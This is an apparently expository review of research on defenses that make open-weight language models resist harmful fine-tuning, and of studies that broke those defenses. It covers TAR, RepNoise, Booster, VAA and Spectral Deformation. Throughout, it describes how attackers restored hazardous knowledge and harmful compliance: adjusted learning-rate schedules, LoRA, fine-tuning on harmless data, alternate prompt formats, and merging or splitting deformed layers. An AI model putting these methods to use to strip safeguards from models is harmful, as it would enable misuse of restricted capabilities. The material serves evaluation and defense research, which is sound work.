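The attacks succeeded with a few more attempts and no new method. Taking the best of five runs is fair because an attacker can also keep the most successful model.

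Qi and colleagues next replaced each team's own fine-tuning program with a widely used one. The attack on RepNoise now worked consistently and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Part of the difference may be due to a flaw in the original program, which trained the model to predict every part of each example, including the question and the filler that makes all examples equally long. The replacement trained it to predict only the answers. Carlini and colleagues had warned about correctable errors of this kind in attacks on image classifiers.

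Besides that flaw, about 75% of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack. When Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets, they again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

For TAR, the replacement program made the attacks more stable. Changing the learning-rate schedule helped further, and the attacks then consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. Qi and colleagues also confirmed the developers' report that LoRA largely broke the defense.

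They object to how the TAR paper summarized its tests. The paper's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same biology text with different settings. Only two used LoRA. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is about 28%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point about image classifiers.

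### Prompts and side effects

Qi and colleagues recovered restricted knowledge from TAR's first released model without fine-tuning it. In the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, the model scored 24.0%, slightly below chance. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another language model read its full replies, accuracy rose above 45%. Adding only a beginning-of-text marker raised the score on the standard test to 39.8%. TAR therefore restricted this model partly by suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

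The corrected model scored between 24% and 28% on the standard test in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues report. Someone testing it only with prompts would have found nothing wrong, although fine-tuning recovered most of its accuracy.

The corrected model also had trouble with harmless biology. Asked what microbiology is, it could produce a string of unrelated word fragments. It solved 4.8% of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. The training evidently harmed its ability to write answers much more than its ability to choose them, since its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers had used to check general ability, dropped only from 65.7% to 55.0%.

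The damage weakens claims of removal because a low score on restricted questions means less when the model also fails at so much else. The first TAR model even complied with more harmful requests than the undefended model (58.3% compared with 22.2% on one benchmark), perhaps because it had lost some of its earlier refusal training.

### Recovery from unrelated data

Qi and colleagues also tried to recover the restricted abilities without showing the model any restricted material. They argue that if training had removed the information, data without that information should not bring it back.

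Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The re-evaluation used two sets of examples, one that taught the model to be more obedient and one that taught ordinary instruction-following. Neither set contained a harmful question or answer, so the knowledge in the harmful answers must have already been in the weights.

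Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests and concluded that RepNoise defends against both kinds of fine-tuning, but their results only partly support this. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training for obedience raised the undefended model from 1.02 to 4.2 and the RepNoise model from 1.03 to 3.4. After training on harmless instruction data, the RepNoise model did worse than the undefended one, scoring 2.13 against 1.68. The two teams also tested different versions of RepNoise, since Rosati's team used different values of *α* and *β* in this experiment than in their main results.

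For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected model on the text its developers had used to preserve permitted biology. This largely restored its accuracy on the restricted questions. The evidence is slightly weakened because the permitted text was somewhat related to the restricted material, and some of it could have helped with the test questions. The developers had split a collection of biology text, setting aside passages that an automatic labeler identified as cellular biology for the model to forget and keeping the rest as permitted text.

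Another result is harder to explain that way. With some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology text teaches very little about computer security, so the model must have kept that knowledge while TAR's training made it hard to use. However, the biology version of TAR was not designed to restrict cybersecurity knowledge, so this is direct evidence about the training's side effects and only indirect evidence about its effect on biology knowledge.

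The experiments show that much of the knowledge was still there. Because neither included a never-trained control, they don't show how much of the final accuracy was recovered and how much the models relearned from the new data. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to be cautious about calling such methods "unlearning" and to test any such claim with different prompt formats and with fine-tuning on unrelated data.

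### TAR's inner loop and learned gradient masking

TAR's objective has the same structure as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, except that the attacker simulated during training changes the model's weights instead of an image. Training can therefore succeed merely by making the simulated attack fail, as often happened in single-step adversarial training.

Tamirisa and colleagues saw something similar in an early design of TAR, which trained the model to raise the attacker's loss. The model learned to make this loss explode during the first few steps of the simulated attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. This satisfied the training objective without stopping the attacker. The team then rewarded uncertainty instead, which has a fixed maximum, so an extreme value at one step cannot make up for low values at the others. With this change, the simulated attacks failed at every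 step.

The protection still depended on what the developers had simulated in training. They varied the inner loop from 8 to 64 steps, and longer loops made attacks on the finished model stall for longer before they began to make progress. One kind of attack fine-tunes the model on permitted and restricted text in turn. Such attacks raised accuracy to 58.7% when the developers left them out of training, but accuracy was 29.7% when they included them. The developers present this as a sign that they can patch weaknesses one at a time, which is true, but it also suggests that an attacker needs to find only one kind of fine-tuning that they left out.

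A 64-step inner loop is less like multi-step adversarial training, which held up in tests, unlike the single-step kind, than the number of steps might suggest. An attack on an image has to stay within a small limit, and most of the damage it can do comes early. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, a 20-step attack did only slightly more damage than a 7-step one. Fine-tuning has no such limit on how far the weights can move, so 64 steps are a much poorer substitute for 1,000 than 7 are for 20.

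Qi and colleagues also examined two failed attacks on TAR to see why they failed. In both runs, the gradients were extremely large during the first steps and the loss spiked. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights that broke the model. To test this, they adapted the attack to TAR by designing a schedule that starts with smaller steps. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and accuracy recovered.

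TAR resembles the image defenses in that exploding gradients are one of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described, but the study does not demonstrate that TAR masks gradients. The successful attacks followed the model's own gradients, with smaller steps at the start. Sometimes they needed only a different order of examples. If the gradients had pointed in useless directions, as they did near the training pictures in single-step adversarial training, smaller steps alone would probably not have helped. TAR is closer to the single-weight model at a learning rate of 1.1, where the slope pointed the right way but the step was too long.

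Even that explanation is incomplete. The attacks used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a gradient a thousand times larger does not produce a step a thousand times longer. Qi and colleagues measured the gradients' size but not their direction. A direct test for masking could compare progress along TAR's gradients with progress along random directions or an undefended copy's gradients, as Tramèr and colleagues did for image classifiers.

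Qi and colleagues report no gradient measurements for RepNoise, so there is less evidence to go on. Its failure resembles that of the ensemble diversity defense, whose developers had tested it with attacks that were too weak. The study does establish that both RepNoise and TAR are brittle. Attacks within their stated threat models succeeded, and the methods' developers had missed these attacks in their original tests or, in the case of LoRA, given them little weight.

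### Higher costs for attackers

Qi and colleagues concede that methods like these may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that better versions may be possible. They also see value in protecting against weaker threats, such as a user who unintentionally damages a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose. TAR's developers offer some evidence that it provides this protection. When they fine-tuned two of their models on economics text at a low learning rate, accuracy on economics questions rose by about 4 to 5 points, while accuracy on the restricted questions changed by at most 2 points.

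TAR did delay deliberate attackers to some extent. An attack on a model protected by an earlier unlearning method made most of its progress in under 20 steps, while TAR usually resisted attacks for 500 steps. The extra computation needed was still small in absolute terms. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps on four GPUs, and their new learning-rate schedule added no noticeable computation. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves write that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

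Qi and colleagues compare the kind of claim they want to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim for TAR would state the kinds of fine-tuning the claim covers, the number of steps, and the share of runs in which the restriction held.

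## Later tests of fine-tuning defenses with longer training and other learning rates

Qi and colleagues had changed several parts of the original attacks on RepNoise and TAR. Two studies from 2026 made much smaller changes. One ran an otherwise unchanged attack for longer, and the other ran an ordinary attack at five learning rates. Together they tested many more defenses and found that most of the resistance did not last.

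### Four kinds of training loss

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning into two strategies, which they call anchoring and self-destruction. The twelve anchoring defenses aim to keep the fine-tuned model from becoming harmful. The three self-destruction defenses try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, leaving it useless to the attacker.

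Across both strategies, they find four kinds of training loss. Each builds on an ordinary loss, *L*(aligned), which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and stays useful on other requests. In the table, *θ* stands for the weights and *R* for a penalty.

| Kind of loss | Form | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Stable region | max over small *δ* of *L*(aligned) at *θ* + *δ*, plus *λ* · *L*(useful) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
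| Removal of harmful information | *L*(aligned) − *β* · *L*(harmful) + *α* · *R* on the representations of harmful text | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | *L*(aligned) + *λ* · *R* at attack(*θ*) | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | *L*(aligned) + a term that makes progress on harmful data damage other abilities | SEAM, SDD |

The stable-region loss has the same form as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, except that the small change *δ* applies to the model's weights or internal activity instead of a picture. (LoX aims for such a region by adjusting the weights directly, without training.)

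Booster's loss comes close to rewarding gradient masking outright. It simulates one step of length *s* down the gradient *g* of the harmful loss, and penalizes the resulting drop in that loss. For a short step, the drop is

*L*(*θ*) − *L*(*θ* − *s* · *g*/|*g*|) ≈ *s* · |*g*|

so the penalty is roughly a penalty on the size of the gradient. A model can satisfy it by making the harmful loss flat at the released weights, whatever the loss does a little farther away. Papernot and colleagues had designed defensive distillation to shrink gradients too.

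Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of the four losses protects the model only against a limited attacker, such as one who stays near the released weights or takes a few steps. Once the weights are public, an attacker can exceed those limits, so the researchers expected resistance to fade as training continued.

### Three passes through the attack data

They tested this on six of the defenses: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each one to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr), then attacked it at three learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack used LoRA to train the model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers for three epochs (3,375 steps).

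The researchers measured each model at 21 points during the attack. A judge model scored the usefulness of its answers to 1,000 other harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured capability as average accuracy on four sets of general multiple-choice questions. Tracking the attack this way resembles Carlini and colleagues' advice to keep adding attack steps until the result stops changing.

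In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses in those runs can't have delayed the attack by much.

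Some attacks also made the model more capable. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

The clear exception was VAA on Zephyr. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful fine-tuning. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defended model's capability was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 after the attack at the highest learning rate. Since the judge scores how useful an answer is, some of the low harmfulness may reflect lower capability rather than greater safety.

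In other runs, capability fell as harmfulness rose. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 at the highest learning rate and then fell to 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about chance level for four-option questions. The model in effect self-destructed, even though VAA is an anchoring defense. CTRAP is designed to cause self-destruction but did less damage on Zephyr, where capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501 and harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. The attack trained only on harmful examples, so mixing in ordinary text might have preserved more capability.

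The study used one random seed per run, one collection of harmful requests and one training objective. Changing the seed had made a large difference for RepNoise and TAR, so single results such as VAA's on Zephyr need repeating. Zloczower and colleagues also tested none of the defenses that aim to remove harmful information, which are the most relevant to claims of removal. Three passes are also still a limited amount of training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

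### The same attack at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, varied the learning rate instead. The paper introduces a defense, Spectral Deformation, and also tests nine earlier methods on Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights. The attack fine-tuned all the weights on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested the model on 255 others. It stopped when accuracy passed 60%, when the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, or after 510 steps.

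The table shows the average number of steps each model took to pass 60% accuracy, over three seeds. If a model did not pass 60%, its final accuracy is in brackets. RMU and ELM are both unlearning methods, and RMU works by scrambling the model's representations of restricted text.

| Model | Accuracy at start | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
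| TAR | 29.0% | Over 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Over 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Over 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

Seven of the nine defended models were still below 60% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but all nine passed 60% after an average of 20 to 66 steps at the highest. TAR gained less than 2 percentage points in 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ about 400 training examples were enough for it to pass 60%.

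Harmful fine-tuning showed the same pattern. At the lowest learning rate, a classifier rated only about 10% of the RepNoise model's answers as harmful after roughly 2,600 steps. At the highest learning rate, it rated more than 60% as harmful after 63 steps.

Every run in a row of the table starts from the same weights, so the difference between the columns must come from the fine-tuning. The failure at 10⁻⁶ is therefore no evidence that the model's knowledge of biology was removed. Success at a higher rate does not prove that the knowledge was still there either, since even a model whose training data left out the hazardous material exceeded 60% at the highest rate, in about 126 steps.

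The undefended model's row provides a baseline for the others. That model started at 48.2% and also needed training to reach 60%, so the step counts do not measure recovery alone. Some of the training probably taught the models how to handle this kind of question. At rates below 10⁻⁶, no run reached the target within 510 steps, including those of the undefended model. A tester who used such a rate without an undefended model for comparison could have mistaken almost any model for a tamper-resistant one.

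The apparent strength of a defense also depends on the learning rate. The RepNoise model took about 1.3 times as many steps as the undefended model at 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 3 times as many at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and more than 5 times as many at 10⁻⁶. The TAR model took at least 3 times as many at every rate, so TAR consistently delayed the attack. These ratios are rough because the step counts are small and the defended models started from lower accuracy.

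### Why the slow runs stalled

Part of the explanation is how far the weights can move. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. Ignoring the schedule's warm-up and slowdown, 510 steps at 10⁻⁶ can move a weight by about 0.0005, which is about a quarter of the 0.002 possible in 66 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

How far the weights can move does not explain the RepNoise results, though. The RepNoise model passed 60% after 40 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶, which can move a weight by at most about 0.0002, but it did not pass 60% in 510 steps at the lower rate, which allowed more than twice that movement. Rosati and colleagues found that when RepNoise and two other methods resisted fine-tuning, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing. They suggest that these defenses leave the loss nearly flat in the directions that matter for the restricted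 material, and that a low learning rate cannot move the model across this flat region.

They tested this by making the loss steeper, enlarging some components of the weights tenfold in 20 layers and compensating elsewhere so the model's outputs stayed the same. RepNoise and RMU, which had both failed to reach 60% in 510 steps, now reached it in 26 and 23 steps. Fine-tuning the undefended model also got faster, but by a smaller factor, from 100 steps to 20. Larger batches, which make each gradient less noisy, mostly did not help, so noise was probably not the main cause of the resistance.

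The explanation fits TAR less well. After the same change, at least one TAR run broke down, and average accuracy reached only 51%. For RepNoise and RMU, however, the result looks much like gradient masking, because fine-tuning starts where the gradients are barely useful, and a change that doesn't alter the model's behavior makes them useful again.

### Other optimizers and other data

The optimizer matters for similar reasons. Adam, the method behind AdamW, takes steps that hardly depend on the slope's size, unlike plain gradient descent. In the earlier one-weight example, replacing *w* with *u*/10 slowed gradient descent a hundredfold. The same change slows Adam only tenfold, because its first step would move *u* by the full learning rate of 0.1 whatever the slope, and so move *w* by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

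*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to slow relearning by gradient descent. But when its developers used Adam to retrain an image generator, the method was about as vulnerable as existing ones.

Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimizers that use more information about the shape of the loss. With one of them, Sophia, six defended models passed 60% in an average of 36 to 86 steps at its lowest learning rate. With another, Muon, none of the six passed 60% within 765 steps at the lowest rate, but neither did the undefended model, so that run gives no information about the defenses.

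Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used a better control. They taught a small Llama model facts about fictional people, made it unlearn a tenth of them, and compared it with a model that had never seen that tenth. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the forgotten text an attacker could extract after one pass of fine-tuning on all the facts. NPO trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and FRP, the team's own method, deletes weights that matter mainly for those answers.

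| Learning rate | Never trained | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, RMU looked like the most thorough method, because less text could be extracted from its model than from the never-trained model. At 10⁻⁵, RMU was by far the worst. At 10⁻⁴, the methods looked almost equal, but only because fine-tuning had badly damaged every model.

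Changing the attack data had a similar effect. RMU's score stayed at 0.038 when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the forgotten facts alone, but reached 0.461 when they added the other facts. The larger set also had about ten times as many examples per pass, so the increase can't be attributed to content alone. Plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ recovered almost nothing from any model. They conclude that a setting that recovers nothing under any method can't be used to judge robustness, and they exclude such settings from their comparison.

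Many relearning tests still use a single setting. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes every model on 50 documents at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and claims only to rank methods at that budget. This caution is justified because RMU's rank in the other study depended on the learning rate.

Some rankings are more stable. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, attacked eleven models for 500 steps and scored each by multiplying its error rate on hazardous biology by its accuracy on general questions. The strongest models did well with all four kinds of attack data, and halving the batch size lowered one undefended Llama's score only from 0.314 to 0.292. But they kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, so their results do not show whether the ranking would hold at other learning rates, the setting that mattered most to Rosati and colleagues.

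TAR came last, with 0.145. Averaged over the attacks, it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and about 14% of the general ones. It had probably stopped giving usable answers to either kind of question.

Searching over settings takes more computing, but researchers can automate it. *TamperBench* (2026) uses 40 trials to find the strongest version of an attack. In the same paper, tuning TAR and Booster against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps generally reduced the harm from that attack, but none of the defenses tested withstood the full-strength version.

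*DETER* (2026) uses the learning rate at which each model relearns fastest, and confirms that relearning is slower or fails at the next lower and next higher rates. The attacker also uses the same optimizer the model was trained with, because a mismatch weakens fine-tuning. The paper reports resistance as the amount of fine-tuning text a model needs to relearn, divided by the amount needed by a baseline trained on filtered data.

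## A defense that leaves the model's function unchanged: Spectral Deformation

When fine-tuning failed on the defenses described so far, testers had to work out whether knowledge was missing or something was obstructing the training. With Spectral Deformation, they already know that nothing was removed, because its developers built it to keep the model's outputs the same. An early version appeared at a workshop in 2025, and Rosati and colleagues developed it further in the February 2026 paper that also tested nine earlier defenses at five learning rates. The method resisted fine-tuning better than any of them.

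### Enlarging one layer and compensating in the next

Each layer of a network contains weight matrices, tables of numbers that transform the layer's input. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Spectral Deformation picks a few matrices, usually five at random, and multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each by a number *α*. Directly after each modified matrix, it inserts a new layer that shrinks the same directions by *α*.

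If the original matrix is *θ* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and *U* and *V* hold the directions, the change amounts to writing it as a product of two matrices:

*θ* = (*U* Σ Σ̃⁻¹ *U*ᵀ) (*U* Σ̃ *V*ᵀ)

Here Σ̃ holds the enlarged singular values, the right-hand factor is the enlarged layer, and the left-hand factor is the compensating layer. If the original layer stretches some direction by 3 and *α* is 10,000, the enlarged layer stretches it by 30,000 and the compensating layer then multiplies it by 1/10,000, which restores the factor of 3.

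The procedure uses no training and no data about the behavior to be restricted. Changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes under 15 seconds. The table shows the change in a language model's scores, in percentage points except for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. WMDP is the test of hazardous knowledge from the TAR experiments, and the next four columns are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

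| Multiplier *α* | WMDP | MMLU | Winogrande | ARC | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.01 |
| 100,000 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.02 |

In exact arithmetic every entry would be zero, so the small differences come from rounding. Even with a multiplier of 1 billion, the model's score on the hazardous questions stayed the same.

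### How sharp curvature slows training

A model with two adjustable weights, *u* and *v*, and a fixed multiplier *a* shows why this makes training harder:

*f* = *a*·*u*·*x*₁ + *v*·*x*₂

Suppose the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are uncorrelated and of unit size, and training aims to bring *a*·*u* to a target *p* and *v* to a target *q*. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, (*a*·*u* − *p*)² and (*v* − *q*)². Its curvature, how fast the slope changes as a weight moves, is *a*² for *u* and 1 for *v*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* multiplies the error *a*·*u* − *p* by 1 − *a*²*η* and the error *v* − *q* by 1 − *η*.

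With *a* = 1 and a learning rate of 1, both errors vanish in a single step. If *a* is instead 100 and the starting value of *u* is divided by 100, the model starts as the same function, but the curvature for *u* is 10,000. Any learning rate above 0.0002 then makes the first error grow. At 0.001, it becomes nine times larger with every step. At 0.0001, the first error vanishes in one step, but the second shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so reducing it a hundredfold takes ln(100)/0.0001, or about 46,000 steps.

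In the earlier one-weight example, where *w* became *u*/10, an attacker could restore the original training speed by raising the learning rate. That does not work here, because the rate that *v* needs makes the error in *u* grow rapidly. The attacker could still remove both errors in one step by giving each weight its own learning rate, 0.0001 for *u* and 1 for *v*.

Rosati and colleagues prove that in networks with several layers, the largest curvature is at least a chosen layer's largest singular value multiplied by factors that depend on the neighboring layers. Those factors can be close to zero if the layers' directions are badly aligned, which is one reason to enlarge 25 singular values instead of one.

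They also relate curvature to the number of training steps. For a loss with a single smooth valley, the fastest possible method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within *ε* of the lowest loss after about

*d* · √(2*L*/*ε*)

steps, where *L* is the largest curvature and *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Language models do not have such simple losses, but the formula shows what is wrong with judging removal by step counts. Making a model forget something should increase *d*, since the weights then have farther to go, while Spectral Deformation increases *L*. A tenfold rise in *d* and a hundredfold rise in *L* have the same effect on the number of steps. Rosati and colleagues think that increasing *d* has little potential as a defense, because a pretrained model's weights are already close to good settings for most tasks.

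### Relearning tests with and without prior unlearning

The main tests used the same attack and five learning rates as the comparison of earlier defenses. Each run stopped when accuracy on the biology questions passed 60%, when perplexity doubled, or after 510 steps. An undefended model learned too slowly at rates below 10⁻⁶ and broke down at rates above 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The defense lowers the upper end of this range, which is the highest stable learning rate. If that rate falls below 10⁻⁶, no learning rate is both stable and fast enough to be useful to an attacker. Rosati and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a multiplier of about 1 million, the reciprocal of the lowest useful rate, although smaller ones often sufficed. The lower end of the range depends on the 510-step budget, so an attacker who trains for much longer might find a usable rate below it.

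They counted a doubling of perplexity, which they call divergence, as a success for the defense, since a ruined model is of no use to an attacker. This is a sensible standard for a safeguard, but it reverses the meaning of the step counts from the earlier tests, where a high count meant strong resistance. A low count now usually means that the model collapsed early.

Most of the experiments applied Spectral Deformation to a model that had first gone through ELM, one of the unlearning methods from the earlier comparison. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues repeated them on a Llama 3 model without unlearning. The table gives the average number of steps before the runs stopped, with the final accuracy in brackets. Every run with a multiplier of 10,000 diverged.

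| Learning rate | ELM only | ELM, then *α* = 10,000 | No unlearning | No unlearning, *α* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 120 (61.6%) | 13 (20.4%) | 93 (60.7%) | 16 (24.4%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 (64.4%) | 10 (22.4%) | 26 (61.7%) | 10 (21.6%) |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 (63.7%) | 10 (21.6%) | 26 (66.7%) | 10 (23.3%) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26 (65.8%) | 10 (21.7%) | 20 (65.9%) | 10 (21.4%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 (65.1%) | 10 (19.0%) | 16 (63.3%) | 10 (17.5%) |

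Rosati and colleagues write that leaving out the unlearning "hardly makes any difference". The model in the last column answered about 51% of the questions correctly before the attack, because no one had tried to remove the knowledge. After an average of 10 to 16 steps of training on more questions of the same kind, depending on the learning rate, its accuracy was around the 25% expected from guessing. A tester who checked only whether fine-tuning could raise accuracy above 60% would have ranked this model as more resistant than the nine defenses that aimed to restrict such knowledge, including TAR and RepNoise.

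The ELM model relearned almost as fast as the ordinary one, so it had probably lost little knowledge. Comparing the two deformed models therefore cannot show how a model would behave if its knowledge had been thoroughly removed. But the last column alone is enough to show that resistance to fine-tuning does not imply removal, regardless of how well ELM works.

Unlearning did seem to matter when the multiplier was small. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, some runs didn't diverge, whether the model had been treated with ELM or had no unlearning, and average accuracy ended at 42% and 45% respectively. When the researchers applied GradDiff, another unlearning method, beforehand, all three runs diverged within an average of 20 steps, at 18% accuracy. They think this suggests that combining different kinds of defense could be worthwhile.

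### Harmful fine-tuning and other models

Training a model to answer harmful requests was harder to block. With a multiplier of 10,000, some runs at four of the five learning rates did not diverge. A multiplier of 1 million made every run diverge within about 10 steps, and the classifier then rated less than 5% of the answers as harmful. The classifier sometimes flags garbled text as harmful, so a collapsed model can score high even if the attack failed.

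A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. The model defended with RepNoise resisted about 2,600 steps of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. After Spectral Deformation with a multiplier of 1,000, its share of harmful answers reached 70% in an average of 40 steps, and none of the runs diverged. The larger singular values increased the gradients without making training unstable. The same operation, with a tenfold enlargement, undid RepNoise's resistance in the earlier biology tests.

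The defense also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, against an attack that used LoRA at three learning rates. Without the defense, the attack succeeded in an average of 193 to 580 steps, but a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge.

Rosati and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion from which other researchers had tried to erase the ability to produce nudity. A detector counted 59 instances of nudity in its pictures before a LoRA fine-tuning attack and an average of 311 after it. When Rosati's team deformed all 48 matrices that link the text prompt to the picture, with a multiplier of 10,000, the count after fine-tuning was 0. This is lower than the original 59, which suggests that the generator had broken down. In related tests on restoring an erased painting style, some fine-tuned generators produced only black images.

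### Optimizers that adjust to curvature

Since separate learning rates solve the two-weight example, an optimizer that adapts its steps to each weight might defeat the defense. AdamW already adapts its steps this way to some degree. Rosati and colleagues also tried Sophia and AdaHessian, which estimate the curvature for each weight, and Muon, which evens out the size of its updates across the directions of a whole matrix. The table gives the smallest multiplier they tested at which every run diverged at every learning rate.

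| Optimizer | Learning rates | Final accuracy without the defense | Multiplier at which all runs diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62% to 66% | 2,500 |
| Sophia | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 58% to 63% | 1,000 |
| AdaHessian | 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 62% to 66% | 10,000 |
| Muon | 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 29% to 61% | 100,000 |

Muon performed best against the defense. With a multiplier of 1,000, it even trained the defended model faster than the undefended one. At its highest learning rate, for example, it passed 60% after an average of 140 steps instead of 316. But no optimizer overcame the larger multipliers.

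The two-weight example is easier to optimize than a deep network because the slope for *u* does not depend on *v*. In a deep network, the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Suppose an output is *c*·*b*·*w*, where *w* is a weight in an earlier layer, *b* = 10,000 belongs to the enlarged layer and *c* = 0.0001 to the compensating one. The slope of the output with respect to *w* is *c*·*b*, or 1. If training raises *c* by 0.0001, that slope doubles, and the step size that suited *w* before is now wrong. An optimizer that treats each weight separately does not account for these interactions.

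Rosati and colleagues confirmed this on a network small enough that they could compute all its curvatures. They trained it to tell apart points on two intertwined spirals. After the deformation, the sharpest curvature was mostly between weights in different layers. They searched for each optimizer's best settings before and after the deformation. Adam's best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy dropped from 81% to 65%. The accuracy of KFAC, a method that accounts for some interactions between weights, dropped from 84% to 62%.

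Exploding gradients in classifiers also blocked attacks without making the model robust. The successful attacks there also relied on knowledge of how the defense worked, and none of these optimizers was designed with that knowledge.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Rosati and colleagues state that Spectral Deformation "is not secure" because an attacker can merge each enlarged layer with the layer that compensates for it. They did not try to hide the change because they had found a more general limit that would also apply to a hidden version.

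A defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, provided that the inputs are bounded and the fixed functions between layers do not amplify them much, as in most current networks. An attacker can then spread the enlarged singular values over additional layers until none is large enough to disrupt training. Like the defense, this leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The number of added layers grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, so raising the multiplier from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the number of added layers. The model's size grows in proportion to that number.

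In a test on one deformed layer of the ELM model, three added layers undid a multiplier of 1 billion, and accuracy passed 60% after 30 steps. Undoing the defense took more computation when it covered the whole network. For a small model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the model about 4 times larger to undo a multiplier of 100,000. Undoing a multiplier of 10 million required a model about 10 times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

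The theorem does not cover every kind of fine-tuning resistance. Rosati and colleagues found that the earlier defended models had singular values close to those of the undefended model, with none above about 15, so those defenses do not work by sharpening the loss. Testers can also check for Spectral Deformation simply by looking for singular values in the thousands.

### Safety and security uses

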